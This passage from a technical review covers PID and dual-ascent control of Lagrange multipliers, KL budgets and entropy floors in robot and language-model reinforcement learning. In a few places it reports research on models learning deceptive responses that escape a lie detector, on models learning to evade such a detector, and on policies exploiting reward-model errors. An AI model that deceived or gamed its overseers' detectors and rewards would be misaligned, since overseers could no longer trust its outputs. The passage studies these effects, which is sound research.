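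They traced the loss on another Doggo task by plotting λ/(1 + λ), the share of each policy update that goes to reducing cost. At a gain of 0.1, this share jumped between its extremes, so some updates gave almost no weight to the reward and others gave almost none to the cost. As a result, the cost held steady but the policy learned the task poorly. The multiplier was now oscillating instead of the cost. In the simple delay model described earlier, swings grow without limit at high gains, but here they couldn't because a share has to stay between 0 and 1.

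Adding a proportional term allowed a lower integral gain. With proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of sampling noise for integral gains above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for integral gains below 0.1. The proportional term also reduced summed violations in all four tasks examined closely, until the integral gain reached about 0.1 and dominated the response. Each point averaged only four runs, but the direction was the same for all three types of robot. Dual ascent didn't reach the best combinations of high reward and low violation at any gain tested.

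The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on Doggo, the task used to demonstrate it. On two simpler tasks, the researchers also raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on one and from 50 to 100 on the other. With derivative control, the cost climbed to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less.

### What happens when rewards change scale

Neither the proportional nor the derivative term removes the dependence on reward scale. Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards of the PointGoal1 task by 0.1, 1 and 10 while keeping the gains at 0.001 (integral) and 0.1 (proportional). The correct multiplier is proportional to the reward scale, so the three runs behaved very differently. At a scale of 10, the multiplier had not reached its full value by the end of training, as if the gains had been divided by ten. With dual ascent, an integral gain of 0.1 at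 a reward scale of 10 matched a gain of 0.01 at a scale of 1 and 0.001 at a scale of 0.1.

Only gradient-norm scaling, described earlier, made the learning curves match across reward scales. Stooke and colleagues also tried an alternative based on KL divergence, which compares how far a reward-only update and a cost-only update would each move the policy. It worked, but less uniformly. So PID control widened the range of usable gains at a given reward scale, but handling changes in that scale required a separate method.

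### A comparison with no overall winner

In the March 2026 revision of their study, Spoor and colleagues compared dual ascent and PID with an empirical optimum, the fixed multiplier that best matched a given cost limit. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in which a point robot navigates among hazards and four in which a simulated body must run fast without exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to measure how much reward was available at each level of cost. They then made the comparison at two cost limits. They used ten random seeds throughout, for a total of 2,480 runs.

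The best fixed multiplier ranged from 0.07 to 7.95 across tasks and limits, a factor of more than 100, even though all runs used gradient-norm scaling. Retraining with the chosen multiplier often missed the limit. On one task with a limit of 25, the final cost was 4.8, and on another with a limit of 400, it was 506.

Dual ascent kept average cost over the last 5% of training within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, while PID and the fixed multiplier each did so in 9. In the 4 combinations where dual ascent exceeded the limit, it did so by at most 11%. Among methods that met the limit, dual ascent had the highest reward in 7 combinations, PID in 6 and the fixed multiplier in 2. No method met the limit in the remaining combination.

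PID's worst result was on PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, where its final cost was 27.5, compared with 9.1 for dual ascent. PID also earned a higher reward, 22.3 compared with 6.6, because its policy behaved much as if the limit were 25. The table gives the final costs for the four navigation tasks at the limit of 10.

| Task | Chosen fixed multiplier | Cost, fixed | Cost, dual ascent | Cost, PID |
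|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 1.07 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| PointPush1 | 2.24 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| PointGoal1 | 4.67 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| PointButton1 | 7.95 | 11.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 |

This may not contradict the Safety Gym results, because the proportional gain of 0.0001 was no larger than the integral gain, and the derivative gain was 0. The accumulated sum already contains the current error, so a proportional term of that size only counts that error twice. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains about 100 times their integral gains in the experiments for which they state both. This ratio doesn't depend on the units of cost, so different scaling in the two code bases can't explain the difference in ratios.

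The integral gain was also very low. As the equations are written, it was 350 times smaller than the step size for dual ascent. Every multiplier started at 1, and PID met the limit only on PointCircle1, where the required value was close to 1. If the code updated the multiplier once per epoch, a run had 1,750 updates. A cost 17.5 over the limit throughout would then have raised the multiplier by about 3.1, from 1 to 4.1, while the value required on PointGoal1 was about 4.7. At the same excess, dual ascent could raise the multiplier as much in five updates. Safety-Gymnasium's developers warn of this slow correction.

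The comparison therefore provides little evidence about well-tuned PID control. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single configuration, which they describe as the most commonly used in practice. If so, the result is still useful, because it shows what a developer may get by using PID with someone else's gains. The comparison also measured costs at the end of training, not how many violations occurred during training, which is where the earlier experiments by Stooke and colleagues found the clearest benefit.

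The results for the fixed multiplier are less open to this objection. Spoor and colleagues chose it after 250 runs per task, and it still met fewer limits than dual ascent with one default step size. One reason is that seeds vary, and a fixed multiplier, unlike a feedback rule, can't respond when a run has a higher constraint cost than average. Even so, individual runs under every method sometimes broke a limit that the average satisfied.

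### Estimating the disturbance

Zhang and colleagues use active disturbance rejection control, which treats every influence on the cost other than the multiplier, including the policy's own learning and measurement noise, as part of one unknown disturbance. A running calculation called an observer estimates this disturbance from the cost and its rate of change so that the controller can cancel it.

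The controller also follows a moving target. If training starts with a cost of x₀ that is changing at a rate v₀, the target at time t is

r(t) = d + (x₀ − d) · e^(−ct) + (v₀ + c(x₀ − d)) · t · e^(−ct)

The target starts at the current cost and approaches the limit d smoothly, at a speed set by c. The multiplier therefore isn't updated on the whole initial gap at once.

The method is a PID rule acting on the distance from this target, with a small correction for the target's acceleration. The PID gains are linked through two control gains, k₁ and k₂, and an observer gain, ω. The proportional gain is k₁ + ωk₂, the integral gain is ωk₁ and the derivative gain is k₂ + ω. During training, the code estimates from recent costs how large ω must be for stability and adjusts it. This replaces some hand-tuning, but k₁, k₂ and c still have to be set by hand.

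On the RacecarGoal task, with PPO and a cost limit of 25, dual ascent exceeded the limit in 81% of training episodes, PID in 72%, and the new controller in 47%. The new controller's average cost was 30, still above the limit, compared with 54 for dual ascent and 49 for PID. Violation rates varied by about 20 percentage points between seeds. With DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored experience, the differences in violation rate on the same task were four points or less. On RacecarButton, dual ascent violated the limit less often than the new controller with both algorithms.

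Some of the reduction in violations came from caution. On a hopping task with TRPO, another policy-gradient algorithm, the controller cut violations from 39% of episodes under PID to 1%, but the reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081. Its average cost was 12.0, less than half the limit, while PID averaged 24.4 and so tracked the target more closely. Giving up some reward for fewer violations may still be a good trade for a robot. On a swimming task, the controller improved both measures, cutting violations from 35% to 11% and raising the reward from 27.7 to 35.7.

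The method's performance depended on its settings. As c varied between 0.05 and 0.25, the violation rate for PPO on RacecarGoal ranged from 33% to 63%, always below PID's 79% in the same test. Removing either the moving target or the adaptive ω raised the rate from 33% to between 54% and 65%. Zhang and colleagues tested only one set of PID gains in these comparisons, so the advantage over well-tuned PID is uncertain. As they added more noise to the swimming task, violations stayed below the noise-free PID baseline, but the reward dropped from 35.7 to 12.4.

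Their stability proof applies to a simplified model in which the multiplier directly changes the acceleration of the cost. They don't claim that the method is safe in every episode or that it converges to the best policy.

### Limits on harm in language models

Josef Dai and colleagues applied the same framework to language models in Safe RLHF (2024), which limits a policy's expected harmfulness score. The method adapts the multiplier λ, which weights the harm penalty, but doesn't adjust the KL penalty's coefficient β to meet any budget.

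Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticize both the harm score and the multiplier. They object to the score because Safe RLHF trains its cost model mainly on comparisons. Five responses to a prompt, for example, have five safety labels but form ten pairs. If one safe response is slightly more harmful than another safe one, the comparisons can push its score above zero, the threshold for calling it unsafe. On 1,000 test examples, the Safe RLHF cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. A classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained directly on safety labels marked 22 safe responses as unsafe and missed eight unsafe ones.

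A feedback rule can't correct errors in the score it uses. If the score is too high for safe answers, the multiplier will keep rising after the model has become safe, and training will make the model less helpful in order to lower an inaccurate score.

As for the multiplier, they argue that adjusting it makes training unstable and guarantees the constraint only on average over iterations. Their alternative, CS-RLHF, fixes λ and charges only for the part of the cost above the limit d:

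E[reward] − λ · max(0, E[cost] − d)

They prove that if rewards are no larger than R_max, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε whenever λ ≥ R_max/ε. A policy that exceeded it by more than ε would incur a penalty greater than R_max, so its total would be below zero. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a total of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the same argument requires a λ twice as large.

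This rectified penalty needs only a large enough coefficient, whereas an ordinary fixed penalty needs exactly the right one because it penalizes every unit of cost, even below the limit. A rectified penalty would also work for a divergence budget. In the earlier two-response example, a budget of 0.1 nats had a Lagrange multiplier of 1.06. If the objective were expected reward minus β · max(0, KL − 0.1), every β above 1.06 would give the same optimum, with a probability of 0.72 for the better response. A β of 0.5 would let the divergence rise to 0.33 nats. If the rewards grew tenfold, β would have to exceed 10.6, so the developer would still need some idea of the reward scale.

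The drawback is that the penalty's gradient switches on at the limit and off below it. With a large coefficient, the policy may alternate between updates that mostly reduce cost and updates that ignore it, much like the Doggo runs at high integral gain. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trying several values instead of using the one the theorem requires, and they say the choice depends on the task. At λ = 30, every response they plotted was on the safe side of the threshold, but many safe answers became much less helpful.

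They separated the effects of the two changes by training four models and asking people to judge the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the objective raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 percentage points with the original cost model and by 18.3 points with an accurate one. Changing only the cost model raised it by 11.3 points. The prompts came from the dataset that Pandit and colleagues had built for this purpose. The judgments concern finished models, so the table can't show whether training oscillated less.

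Pandit and colleagues object to averages, and their theorem avoids averaging over the successive policies of a training run. But the CS-RLHF training objective still limits only the expected cost over prompts and responses. They accept this because, they argue, a limit on every response would make training brittle.

### Guarantees for an average of policies

Many convergence proofs for dual ascent concern the average of all the policies visited during training. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and training alternates between policies with costs of 0 and 50. The average cost meets the limit, but the developer will deploy one policy, probably the last, and its cost could be 50. To deploy the average, the developer would have to store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the network weights would produce a different policy, which the proofs don't cover.

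*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates the gap with a problem in which one variable tries to raise a product and the other tries to lower it. With a single number on each side, x maximizes xy while y minimizes it, and the solution is x = y = 0. Each step of the standard method is

x_{t+1} = x_t + αy_t

y_{t+1} = y_t − αx_t

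Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + α², so the point spirals outward. If α is 0.1 and the starting point is one unit away, the point is 1.64 units away after 100 steps. The average of the first 100 points is 0.26 units away and keeps getting closer as long as α is small enough for the length of the run.

In constrained preference training, the KL penalty adds curvature on the policy's side, which damps the rotation. But the Lagrangian is still linear in the multiplier, and the paper argues that this is enough to prevent a general guarantee for the last policy.

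It proposes optimism as the remedy, which means acting on a prediction of the next step. Each iteration first computes a provisional policy and a provisional multiplier. It then updates the actual policy using the provisional multiplier, and the actual multiplier using the provisional policy's cost. Apart from the floor at zero, the provisional multiplier equals the accumulated violation plus the latest violation counted a second time. This is PI control with equal gains, the same ratio that Spoor and colleagues used. In the delay model, with a policy that closes 10% of its gap per batch, such a small proportional term raises the gain at which oscillation begins by about a tenth at most. The guarantee must therefore rely mainly on small steps and on solving each policy update well.

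With these updates, the last policy converges to the optimum under three main assumptions: some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, rewards are bounded, and the reference policy gives every allowed response some minimum probability. This version of the theorem treats the policy as an arbitrary distribution. For a neural network, the last policy only gets near the optimum, and how near depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. The theorem's suggested step sizes depend on the largest possible reward, so the developer needs to know the reward scale here too.

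Most convergence proofs assume that the multiplier changes slowly, but for a robot, slow change is itself a problem. Stooke and colleagues point out that training may pass through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### From robot costs to KL budgets

The dependence on reward scale and the loss of reward at high gains both carry over directly to preference optimization. If β swings widely from batch to batch, the average divergence may look well controlled while many updates mostly undo the previous ones.

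Zhang and colleagues expect a new robot policy to be far over its cost limit, in which case the first errors raise the multiplier. A language model instead starts training with a KL divergence of zero, so the first errors lower the multiplier, β. Under the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues with no derivative term, β would stay at zero until the divergence passed the budget, making some overshoot almost certain. The derivative term helped in the closest robot experiments, where the limit rose partway through training and the cost had to climb toward it.

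A moving target would also suit this case. For a divergence that starts at zero, the formula above can be simplified by giving the target an initial slope of zero:

r(t) = δ · (1 − (1 + ct) · e^(−ct))

In the earlier simulation with a budget of 6 nats, dual ascent overshot to 8.0 nats. If the same rule follows this target with c = 0.1 per batch, the divergence peaks at 6.2 nats, but it first reaches the budget around batch 62 instead of batch 12. In a short training run, that delay might matter more than the overshoot.

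Summed violations are a poor measure of a divergence controller, though they matter a great deal for a robot, because a brief overshoot does no physical harm when the model is only writing answers for a reward model to score. The measure should also count errors on both sides of the limit. A language model that has used half its budget is hard to compare with one that has used all of it, whereas a robot that stays at half its safety limit is just safer.

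Overshoot could still have lasting effects. Training uses only responses that the policy produces, so if the policy has nearly stopped giving some kind of answer, training will rarely include the samples needed to bring that answer back. The divergence may return to the budget before the policy recovers the lost variety.

KL is also easier to estimate because each batch provides more samples. A batch of 512 responses gives 512 samples of the divergence, whereas a batch in the Safety Gym experiments contained about 13,300 steps, or roughly 13 full episodes, for estimating the cost. A KL limit is also always achievable, while a robot may have a cost limit that no policy can meet.

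Because overshoot is tolerable, a developer can also save checkpoints and deploy one whose divergence is close to the budget, even if training never settles. Guarantees about the last policy therefore matter less than they do for a robot that learns in the field. But a policy that crosses the budget in the middle of an oscillation is still responding to earlier values of β, so it may not have the best reward available at that divergence. The developer would need to compare several such checkpoints on a trusted measure of quality.

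## Language models trained to a KL target

Researchers who train language models to a KL target have mostly done so to make runs comparable. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at very different divergences. If one of two runs has a better reward model but also drifts further, either difference could explain why its answers are better. Holding both runs at the same KL rules out the difference in drift as an explanation.

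Almost all of the published evidence shows only that a controller holds a model near its KL target. A record of measured KL is enough to show this. Showing that the controller produces better models requires comparing them with models trained at a well-chosen fixed β, using a measure other than the learned reward.

### Eleven models held at 0.15

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the largest test. They studied a form of preference training in which a lie detector helps label the responses, and they expected the amount of deception to depend on how far the policy moved. A fixed coefficient gives different divergences at different model sizes, so they held KL at 0.15 for five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. A run used about 220,000 responses in batches of 512, or roughly 430 batches.

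Their controller follows the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues, with these settings:

| Setting | Value | Effect on β |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional gain | 5 | KL 0.01 over target adds 0.05 |
| Integral gain | 0.01 | KL 0.01 over target for 100 batches adds 0.01 |
| Derivative gain | 50, with smoothing of 0.99 | KL 0.01 above its recent average adds 0.005 |
| Starting value | 0.05 | applies to the first batch |
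| Floor | 0.05 | β never goes lower |

The modified rule differs from the original in three ways. It smooths the batch-to-batch change in KL, because single-batch estimates are noisy. It sets negative changes to zero only after smoothing, because otherwise random rises would count and random falls would not, and noise alone would push the penalty up. It also adds a floor that keeps β from collapsing when KL dips below the target for a while.

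The derivative gain looks large, but the smoothing cancels most of it. If d̄_t is the smoothed change, then

d̄_t = 0.99 · d̄_{t−1} + 0.01 · (KL_t − KL_{t−1})

Adding up these steps from the start of training, when KL is zero, gives

d̄_t = 0.01 · (KL_t − average of earlier KL)

where the average gives most weight to roughly the last 100 batches. Multiplying by 50 leaves a gain of 0.5 on the gap between KL and its own recent average, a tenth of the proportional gain. The term therefore gives little early warning. Even if that average is still zero, β doesn't rise above its floor until KL reaches about 0.145.

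With these gains, the controller is close to a proportional rule with a floor, and a proportional rule can sustain a penalty only while KL stays above its target. For the proportional term alone to hold β at 0.2, KL would have to stay at 0.19. The integral term corrects this slowly, because an excess of 0.04 adds only 0.0004 to β per batch, or about 0.17 over a whole run.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report that KL stayed close to the target without oscillation or overshoot, and they illustrate this with a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. An offset of a few hundredths would be compatible with that description. They also list the coefficients that the controller chose for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in one run for each of five detector settings:

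| Share of lies the detector caught | Median β | Mean β | Highest β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.5% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 7.76 |
| 69.5% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 79.8% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 90.3% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 98.3% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The detector affects training only through the labels. All five runs used the same model, target and algorithm, but the median coefficient varied by a factor of 2.2. This is direct evidence that a good β depends on the reward, even when the reward models have the same architecture and training recipe.

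KL tracked the target less smoothly in the first run. With these gains, a β of 7.76 implies a measured KL of about 1.5, ten times the target, in at least one batch. One such batch would raise the mean β over 430 batches by only about 0.02, but the mean is 0.10 above the median, so β must have been high in other batches too. It is unclear from these numbers whether the policy moved that far or the estimate was wrong, but they don't fit a claim that no run overshot the target.

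### One set of gains and a fixed-β comparison

The appendix gives one set of gains for all eleven models, which also shared a learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. This is the best evidence so far that a KL controller doesn't need retuning for larger models. *Pixelis*, by contrast, advises retuning its gains for other sizes.

Other parts of the design made the transfer easier. The gains have the same units as the step size in dual ascent, reward per nat squared, so they fail to transfer mainly when the reward changes scale. Every reward model was trained with the same loss on labels that followed the same rule. The training algorithm, CISPO, further reduces the effect of reward scale by normalizing each response's advantage against the other responses to the same prompt. The experiment therefore tested the gains across a 400-fold range of Llama sizes but only a narrow range of reward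 scales.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also repeated the Llama runs with a fixed coefficient. As they expected, KL then differed between sizes. It was also higher with weaker detectors, because undetected lies earned the most reward, which offset the KL penalty for drifting further. But the share of responses that were deceptive and escaped detection was nearly the same with and without the controller.

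This comparison isolates the controller because only the rule for β changed. The controller made KL more uniform but left deception almost unchanged. That is reassuring for the study's conclusions, but it weakens the original reason for controlling KL, since runs with very different divergences had similar amounts of deception. The comparison is also small. A later regression analysis used five of the fixed-coefficient runs and 59 of the main Llama runs. The fixed-coefficient comparison measured only deception, so it doesn't show whether the controller made the answers better or worse in other ways.

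### A range held during test-time training

*Pixelis* trains an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and video with tools that zoom, track objects and read text. Its PID controller has a KL target of 0.15 nats per token and a target range of 0.10 to 0.20. The controller runs in two stages of training. In the first, the model is rewarded for correct answers and well-organized tool use, and KL is measured against the fixed supervised model. In the second, the model keeps learning from unlabeled test questions by treating its own majority answer as correct.

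In the second stage, the penalty measures KL from a moving average of the policy's weights, which keeps 99% of its previous value at each update. This average trails the policy by about 100 updates, so holding KL from it at 0.15 limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves from its starting point. The supplement adds a cap of 0.2 on KL from the supervised model in both stages, which would also limit total drift.

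Over 8,000 updates, median KL was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile about 0.19, while accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%. Without the KL control, KL exceeded 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. This ablation shows that self-training on majority answers needs some restraint, but not that the restraint has to adapt, because the comparison was with no control rather than a fixed β. The plot of the collapse also compares two combinations of features, and the stable one includes a particular way of retrieving examples and voting on answers as well as the penalty and the moving average.

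The voting method alone affected KL. When the model trained on a simple majority vote, the 95th percentile of KL was 0.29, well outside the intended range. With 30% of the votes deliberately flipped, it was 0.31 under simple voting and 0.21 under a scheme that weights votes by confidence and skips unclear cases. The quality of the reward signal can affect how closely a run follows its KL target as much as the gains do.

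Like Ziegler and colleagues, *Pixelis* uses the range to compare training methods fairly. It matches their KL on the same base model so that a method can't score higher just by drifting further. For example, replacing its reward for coherent tool use with a simpler smoothness term lowered accuracy by 0.7 points at the same KL.

### A limit that moves with the reward

Maity (2026), in *SAFE*, applies PID control to RLHF in a different way. The controller leaves the penalty's strength alone and moves the KL threshold τ at which the penalty starts. Its input is the growth of the reward:

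e_t = (rise in smoothed reward since the last update) − 0.001

τ_t = φ_t · (τ_base + PID output), kept between 0.1 and 0.6

penalty = λ · g_t · max(0, smoothed KL − τ_t)²

Here λ is a fixed coefficient, not a learned multiplier. The factor φ_t depends on the phase of training, ranging from 1.5 during warm-up to 0.8 on a plateau. The factor g_t strengthens the penalty when the policy's outputs become less random. The controller allows more drift when reward rises faster than 0.001 per update and less when reward stalls.

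This rule is risky when the reward is learned. If the policy starts exploiting an error in the reward model, its reward will rise quickly and the controller will loosen the limit. Maity hopes that other parts of the method will resist such exploitation, but did not test this.

The accumulated term also responds less to training than it appears to. The sum of the errors up to update t equals the total rise in smoothed reward minus 0.001t. In the experiment, average reward rose only from 0.711 in the first third of training to 0.731 in the last third, so after the early gains the sum fell by almost 0.001 per update until it reached its lower limit of −1. For most of the run, the term worked much like a fixed schedule that tightens the threshold over time.

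Maity trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The baselines were ordinary PPO and an earlier version of SAFE that penalized KL only when it was high or rising, with no PID control. Both versions of SAFE use two critics, networks that predict the reward, and favor the lower prediction.

| Measure | PPO | Earlier version | SAFE |
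|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, whole run | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| Mean reward, last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.729 |
| Reward drops of more than 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spikes in the critics' loss | 28 | 1,256 | 435 |

SAFE's average reward was 5% higher than PPO's, but by the end of training the difference was only 0.003. The method mostly made the reward steadier during training. Maity gives a p-value below 10⁻⁷⁵ for the difference in average reward, but the test treats the steps of a run as independent samples, so the p-value is weak evidence of what a second run would show. The scores came from the same reward model used in training, and there was no gold score.

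None of this isolates the effect of the PID controller, because SAFE adds the moving threshold, the randomness factor, the training phases and new smoothing to the earlier version all at once. Maity acknowledges that the contribution of each part is unclear and that the method has at least eight hand-tuned settings.

SAFE's KL figures are also inconsistent, with a mean of 0.173 in one table and −0.053 in another. The earlier version's mean is −0.241. True KL divergence can't be negative, and noise is unlikely to produce an average that far below zero over 2,000 steps. The penalty may be the cause. As written, it puts the plain log-ratio k1 in the loss, which Shah and colleagues found adds noise without restraining the policy. When the code reuses a batch for several updates, such a penalty can lower the probabilities of the tokens in that batch. The measured KL then falls, even below zero,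 while the policy gets no closer to the reference.

A failed run from the same project shows what negative estimates can do to a feedback rule. It used a standard KL penalty with the paired critics:

| Step | Estimated KL | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| 1,450 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 1,500 | 1.36 | 0.59 |
| 1,550 | 2.89 | 0.41 |

Maity argues that the adaptive controller caused the problem by relaxing the penalty while the KL estimate was negative, as if the policy had room to diverge further. By the time the estimate turned positive, the policy was already changing fast. Ziegler and colleagues' rule changes β by at most 2% per batch, so it could have raised β less than threefold in the last 50 steps.

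### Why many developers stopped adjusting β

By 2026, common practice had moved away from KL targets. Many recipes used a small constant β, and others, including those for the large Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, had no reference penalty. The maintainers of TRL, a widely used open-source training library, had removed its adaptive controller. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) reports gains over a fixed β in offline training, but developers with large training budgets have mostly chosen simpler methods.

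Their choices are weak evidence against controllers. A team that drops the reference penalty has decided that it doesn't need to limit this kind of drift, so it has no β to set. Whether preference training should also drop the penalty depends on why these teams did.

General-purpose recipes omit the KL penalty partly because they increasingly use verifiable rewards, which have fewer errors to exploit than learned ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that preference learning is becoming a smaller part of post-training as verifiable rewards spread. This reason for omitting the penalty doesn't apply to a learned preference reward, which still has those errors.

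It may not even hold for every recipe with verifiable rewards, because developers sometimes add a learned component, such as a penalty from a lie detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which models trained with such a penalty could learn to evade the detector. Either a strong enough KL penalty or enough weight on the detector's penalty prevented this.

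Another reason to remove the KL penalty is that it can lower reward. The small penalty that Lambert and colleagues tried on their terminal agent, TMax, reduced collapse but also lowered reward. When a program checks the agent's work, lower reward usually means fewer completed tasks, so removing the penalty makes sense if the team can prevent collapse in other ways. When the reward is learned, some of the lost reward may be reward that the policy would have earned by exploiting the reward model's errors. A developer would need a gold score to tell how much the penalty reduces real quality.

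Developers of agents also worry more about drift from the sampling policy, which a budget measured from the starting model doesn't detect. In He and colleagues' description of RLHF, the penalty toward the starting model is meant to limit reward hacking, and clipping toward the current policy is meant to keep training stable. On that view, it would make sense for a team with trustworthy rewards but unstable training to drop the penalty and strengthen the clipping.

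Preference training usually involves short conversations, and Lambert and colleagues saw no such instability below five turns. The sampling policy can still lag behind the policy being trained. Hollinsworth and colleagues overlapped generation and training to save time, so each update used responses from a slightly older policy. They used both CISPO's clipping, to handle this lag, and the PID controller, to limit drift from the reference.

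Evidence also suggests that a reference penalty helps stability when the reward is learned. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With the rest of the pipeline unchanged, only the runs without the reference penalty took larger and larger steps from one update to the next. The penalized runs stayed stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is higher than the rates common in reference-free methods. In well-tuned runs, KL grew at first and then rose only slowly. These results support keeping a reference penalty in preference training, but the experiment didn't test whether β needs to adapt.

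Some runs don't drift far enough for a budget to matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare their target of 0.15 with the final reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3, an open language model, which ended at a KL of 0.075. A budget of 0.15 would not have constrained that run, and a feedback rule would have lowered β toward its floor throughout the run.

For preference training, the strongest argument for a small constant β may be that most developers need to find only one coefficient. A team that trains one model with one reward model can try a few values, compare the answers and keep the best. With a controller, the team would also have to choose gains and rely on an estimator that can fail. Chai reports better results from adapting β, but for offline training, and none of the reinforcement learning experiments above shows that it gave better answers than a well-chosen fixed value. The argument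 is weaker for a study with many models. Hollinsworth and colleagues had eleven models and five detector settings, or 55 combinations. If each had needed the seven runs that Ramirez and colleagues used to tune one penalty coefficient, matching KL with fixed coefficients would have taken 385 runs.

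## Entropy and diversity as the constrained quantity

A policy can stay within its KL budget and still give almost the same answer every time. Suppose labelers prefer one response to another only 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. At a β of 0.02, within InstructGPT's best range, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148. If the two responses were equally likely under the reference policy, their probabilities become 99.3% and 0.7%, with a KL divergence of only 0.65 nats. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes this kind of narrowing to the alignment stage of training and argues that responses with similar rewards should keep similar probabilities.

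Even when rewards are equal, training preserves any imbalance in the reference policy. If the reference policy favors one of two equally good answers by nine to one, so does π_β. An entropy term changes this. With a price β on KL divergence and a price α on lost entropy, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) · exp( r(x, y)/(α+β) )

Setting α equal to β would reduce a 9:1 ratio to 3:1. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this effect, with fixed weights, to boost rare correct solutions more than common ones.

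Researchers who train reasoning models want diversity for a different reason. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem when every sampled response is the same. A policy that loses diversity early in training may also never find a better approach.

### Three measures of diversity

Token entropy is the policy's average uncertainty about the next token:

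H_token = average over positions of −Σ_v π(v|context) · log π(v|context)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Response-level entropy is −E[log π(y|x)], which adds up the uncertainty over the whole response. Semantic diversity measures how much responses to the same prompt differ in meaning, for example by the distance between their embeddings (vectors that represent meaning).

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose two policies each write 20-token answers to the same question. One always gives the same answer but chooses evenly between two synonyms at ten positions. The other chooses evenly among four different answers at one position and always words each answer the same way.

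| What varies | Token entropy (nats) | Response-level entropy (nats) | Distinct strings | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.35 | 6.93 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Answer | 0.07 | 1.39 | 4 | 4 |

A floor of 0.1 nats per token would accept the policy with one answer and reject the policy with four.

Entropy and diversity seem to agree better in mathematics training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with checkable answers and found a strong positive correlation between entropy and response diversity, reported in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. The mismatch does arise in other media. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) studies flow-based generators, which are common in image generation, and replaces policy entropy with a measure of variety in perceptual features.

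### The soft actor-critic temperature rule

The precedent for an adaptive entropy constraint comes from robotics. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, maximized expected reward subject to a floor H̄ on the policy's average entropy. The multiplier on this floor is the temperature α, the weight on an entropy bonus. Their algorithm takes gradient steps on E[ −α log π(a|s) − αH̄ ], which gives the update

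α_{t+1} = α_t + η · (H̄ − H_t)

where H_t is the measured entropy, η is a step size and α can't be negative. This is dual ascent with the sign of the error reversed, because the limit is now a minimum.

"Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications" introduced a rule that adjusts the temperature automatically to keep entropy above a floor. A fixed temperature, like a fixed β, has to match the size of the rewards, which had made the earlier algorithm brittle. The floor applies to entropy averaged over situations, so a robot can act randomly where the choice of action is unclear and act precisely where the choice matters. The automatic rule worked well on all the simulated tasks, while the fixed-temperature version needed tuning for each one. With the rule, a four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours of real-world training.

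The target entropy still had to be chosen. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual default as −1 nat for each dimension of the action. (Entropy can be negative for continuous actions. A uniform distribution over an interval 0.37 units wide has an entropy of −1 nat.) Zhan and colleagues instead set a budget for the total entropy of a whole trajectory, so that the robot can act more randomly when randomness is useful. On a simulated humanoid, this raised the final return from 10,829 to 12,542. But the target still needed some tuning. They multiplied the default by 20 on two tasks where robots fall over easily and left it unchanged on the other six.

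Language models have no such default. The number of sensible next tokens ranges from one to thousands depending on the preceding text, and vocabulary size doesn't help predict it.

### AEnt's entropy range

An ordinary entropy bonus pulls the policy toward giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, although almost all of those tokens are wrong. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proved an upper bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best reward. One term in that bound is

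α · ( T · log V − log M )

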